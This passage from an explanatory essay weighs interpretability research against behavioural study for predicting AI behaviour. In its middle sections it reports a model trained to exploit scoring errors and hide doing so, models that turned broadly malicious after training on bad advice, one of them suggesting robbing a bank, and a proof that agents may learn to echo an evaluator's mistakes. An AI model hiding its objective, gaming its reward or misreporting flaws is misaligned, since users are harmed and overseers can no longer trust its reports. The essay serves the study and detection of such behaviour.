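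The sparse autoencoders did help reveal an accidental difference between the original two sets of examples. One of the best features for separating the sets responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers removed this difference, which probably made the linear probe more reliable too. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods could uncover such patterns about as well.

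*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) adds to the doubts. In an artificial test where the true features were known, the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues) argues that the poor results mostly come from using the method for the wrong job. According to this paper, sparse autoencoders may be weak at acting on concepts researchers already know, but are especially good at discovering concepts nobody had thought to look for. The question marks fit this view. For prediction, this suggests using a sparse autoencoder to find what might matter, then testing it with a probe or an ordinary experiment.

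### A hidden objective and a toxic persona

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic organised an auditing game to test whether investigators could find something unexpected in a language model. They trained the model to exploit supposed errors in the programs that score models' answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team could only send it prompts and did not find the objective.

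The result suggests that more access helps, but only one team was limited to the model's behaviour, and it might have failed for other reasons. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so their success doesn't show how much the weights contributed. Someone who reads that a model was trained on documents about scoring errors has a strong clue without looking at the model's internal activity.

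OpenAI's research on emergent misalignment better isolates what internal activity contributes. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) showed that GPT-4o became broadly malicious after training on incorrect advice about health, law or car maintenance, not just after training on flawed code. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly.

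To find out what had changed inside the model, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features:

1. They recorded how active each feature was on a set of 44 prompts, before and after the training on bad advice.
2. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most.
3. They artificially raised each of these features in the original GPT-4o, and kept the ones that made it give malicious answers.
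4. They checked that lowering these features in the misaligned models made those models behave better.

Ten features remained. The most powerful, which the researchers called the "toxic persona" feature, was active in every misaligned model they examined. The experiments in steps 3 and 4 show that the features helped to cause the behaviour, rather than just accompanying it.

The increase in the features' activity on a single prompt was also enough to separate the misaligned models in the study from the normal ones. Wang and colleagues report that the toxic persona feature sometimes indicated that a training procedure was causing misalignment before their tests of the model's answers did. They suggest using it as an early warning.

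This is probably the best evidence that internals can predict something ordinary tests have so far missed. But the researchers found the feature by studying models they already knew to be misaligned, and an agent that goes wrong in a different way may not activate it. Behaviour also gave some warning. When they used reinforcement learning to reward reasoning models for bad advice, the models sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona or one called "AntiGPT" in their written reasoning, which an observer can read without the weights.

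*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) uses a similar approach but tries to remove changes that only reflect the subject of the training, so that a model trained on bad medical advice doesn't stand out merely for talking about medicine. It then selects features by hand, giving priority to features associated with harmful content, manipulation or a mocking tone, and to suppressed features associated with refusals or empathy. A person still has to decide which internal changes count as bad character, using concepts taken from behaviour.

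### What rewarding good answers can't guarantee

An observer might hope to learn an agent's beliefs without the weights by training it to answer questions honestly, which means giving the answer it thinks most likely to be true. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studies the limits of this idea. "Latent" means hidden from the people who ask the questions.

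In one of their examples, developers train an agent to judge whether pieces of code are correct, and a human engineer checks its answers. Suppose the engineer is right about every piece of code used in training. The agent might learn to say whether the code is correct, or it might learn to say what the engineer would think, and either rule would earn a perfect score. Later, the agent sees code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice. If it learned the second rule, it will call the code correct even if it has found the flaw.

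Friedl and colleagues call such an agent an evaluation simulator. They prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the agent can learn to predict them, every fully capable agent becomes an evaluation simulator, because copying the mistakes earns the highest reward. They also prove that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator.

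The proofs rely on several assumptions:

- The agent's beliefs form a causal model of its environment, and the agent makes the best possible use of it.
- The agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, so that a question means the same thing to both.
- The developers can reward an answer only on the basis of things they can observe.
- The second result also assumes that the training method is indifferent between agents that do equally well in training.

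Together, the results show that feedback that depends only on behaviour can't guarantee honesty, but they don't show that training will usually produce a dishonest agent. Their weakest point is the assumption that training is indifferent between solutions, because real training favours some over others. In Wurgaft and colleagues' experiments, small networks tended to use simple strategies at first. If honest answers are simpler to produce than predictions of what an engineer would say, training may favour honesty, though nobody knows whether this holds for large models.

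The results also don't show that access to the weights would solve the problem. Friedl and colleagues leave feedback from interpretability methods to future work. A probe trained on the engineer's labels could learn to detect either correct code or code that the engineer would approve, which is the same ambiguity as with the agent. Someone with the weights could also, for example, look for activity that tracks flaws the engineer can't see, but would need another way to confirm what that activity represents.

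The past choices of the medical AI in Bellot and colleagues' example fitted two world models that implied different treatments for the new patients. The weights must contain whatever makes the AI choose one treatment over the other, so researchers could in principle use them to predict its choice, which they could not do from any amount of training behaviour. To do so, they would have to find the relevant part of the network and interpret it correctly.

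### Two accounts of in-context learning

Researchers have explained in-context learning both with and without access to the weights, which allows a direct comparison. Wurgaft and colleagues used the complexity and accuracy of two strategies, memorising and generalising, to predict when small networks would use each. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) studied the same kind of change between strategies by tracing circuits.

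They trained small two-layer networks on sequences of symbols. Each sequence came from one of K sets of rules, and each set gave the probability of the next symbol from the current one. As with the urns, a network could memorise the K sets or generalise from the sequence itself. It could also base its prediction on how often each symbol appeared or on how often each pair did. After the sequence ABABABA, a network that only counts symbols will predict A, which is slightly more common, while one that counts pairs will predict B, because B has always followed A.

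This gives four possible strategies. The researchers calculated the ideal predictions for each and compared them with the networks' predictions, which requires only the networks' outputs. The networks passed through stages, closely following one of the strategies in each. The researchers then blocked connections to find the circuit behind each stage.

The circuit that generalises from pairs is called an induction head. Its first layer attaches a record of the previous symbol to each symbol. Its second layer looks for earlier places where the current symbol appeared and reads off what came next. The memorising circuit turns each pair of symbols into a list of numbers, averages these lists over the whole sequence, and uses the average, called a task vector, to look up the right rules. Inserting the task vector from one sequence while the network was reading another made the network follow the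 rules of the first sequence.

This account explains some things the behavioural one leaves out. According to Gibson and colleagues, the choice between memorising and generalising begins as a race. The induction head takes about the same time to form however many sets of rules there are, but memorising takes longer as the number of sets grows. In their networks, the generalising circuit began to win at about 94 sets. To test this explanation, they slowed only the generalising circuit, which roughly doubled the threshold, and separately helped the network to memorise, which raised it about tenfold.

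Slowing down one circuit doesn't change how complex or accurate either strategy is. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula therefore gives no reason to expect the threshold to move, and a researcher would have to re-estimate the formula's three adjustable numbers. The race also explains why identical training sets can lead to different behaviour. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks on the same 94 sets of rules, varying only their random starting points. Some soon generalised, while others still hadn't after 50,000 training steps. A law based only on the task would make the same prediction for all of them.

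The accounts also differ on networks trained on very large sets. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula implies that a network will always memorise with enough training if memorising is even slightly more accurate. Gibson and colleagues think that a network of a given size can store only a limited number of sets of rules, and that theirs would never memorise if trained on more than roughly 7,000. Both claims are extrapolations. The 7,000 limit comes from a curve fitted to how long the network took to memorise smaller sets, and a second method gave a limit of about 5,000.

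The behavioural account has the advantage of covering more tasks and models. Wurgaft and colleagues applied one formula to three different tasks, including the urn task, in which the networks never formed an induction head. A similar formula worked for Llama, where nobody has traced every circuit involved. The circuit account comes from a tiny network with ten symbols, and the paper only suggests that larger models may divide the work in a similar way.

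The same behaviour can also come from different circuits. Gibson and colleagues found that a simplified network that couldn't form an induction head could still generalise through the task-vector circuit, if the task vector was large enough and the training set varied enough. Someone who looked only for induction heads would wrongly conclude that this network couldn't generalise. Fodor's argument that one law may have many mechanisms therefore applies even to two-layer networks.

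Laws about mechanisms can also fail when conditions change, just as a behavioural law can hold for one agent and not another. Gibson and colleagues predicted how the time needed to form an induction head depends on sequence length. The prediction held for a simple training method, but they acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover some more sophisticated methods.

### When mechanisms are incomplete

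An account of a network's internals may not correctly explain its behaviour. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a case in which two research teams analysed how a network did the same mathematical task. Each team produced a detailed mechanism that seemed valid, but the two mechanisms were inconsistent with each other. Other explanations have seemed convincing and later turned out to be incomplete or wrong.

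Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, point out that many studies find a component that affects a behaviour but don't explain what the component does. For example, researchers had located layers of a GPT model that carried factual information, but later work showed that they couldn't reliably use a fact's location to decide which layers to edit to change it.

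The effort required also grows with the size of the network. Researchers who build up an explanation from the smallest parts usually start with small networks and simple tasks, and Vilas and colleagues note that this method is not guaranteed to work on larger ones. They compare it with projects to map every connection in the brain, which explained much less about thought than expected.

There may also be no single correct way to divide a network into features. Sparse autoencoders find more or fewer features depending on their settings, and one feature under one setting may become several under another. Some researchers take this as a sign that they haven't found the true set of features yet. Williams and colleagues argue that there may be no such set, and that different divisions may be useful for controlling a model, detecting deception or predicting how it will generalise.

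If that is right, the best test of a mechanism, as of a behavioural law, is whether it predicts new data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish this from fitting the data a researcher already has. They also think an explanation is better if it appeals to general principles about neural networks, which current research on mechanisms often neglects. A circuit found in one network may reveal little about the next version of the model, whereas a principle about which circuits form under which conditions could apply to both.

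### How each kind of research helps the other

Williams and colleagues argue that the search for mechanisms depends in several ways on studying behaviour, though the two are often presented as rivals. Researchers first need to know which behaviour to explain. They looked for a toxic persona inside GPT-4o because Betley and colleagues had noticed its strange answers. Researchers also measure the effect of altering a component by how the model's behaviour changes. And, as Marr's work suggested, a model's pattern of errors can rule out some mechanisms before anyone looks inside.

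A case from neuroscience supports this view. According to Vilas and colleagues, scientists had long known which brain circuits were involved in understanding speech, but they began to understand what each part did only after other researchers had proposed the steps that understanding speech requires. Gibson and colleagues followed the same order. They first used the four ideal strategies to identify the stages of training, and then looked for the circuits.

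Studying an agent's internal mechanisms can show where a behavioural law is likely to fail. Suppose an observer finds that a shopping agent always picks the cheapest ticket, and someone with the weights finds that the choice depends on internal activity that responds to the word "sale" rather than to the prices. The observer should then test the agent on a website where the most expensive ticket is on sale. The observer can run this test without the weights, but might never have thought of it without the finding about the mechanism.

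To find out how much the weights add to prediction, researchers could ask several groups to forecast what the same agent will do on websites where it hasn't been tested. The first group would see only the agent's past behaviour, the second could also ask for the probabilities of its actions, and the third would have the weights. Every group should know the same amount about the training data, which the auditing game didn't ensure. Researchers should also record how long each forecast takes. A slightly more accurate forecast that takes three months may have scientific value, but it won't be much use to someone who has to decide this week whether to let the agent buy tickets.
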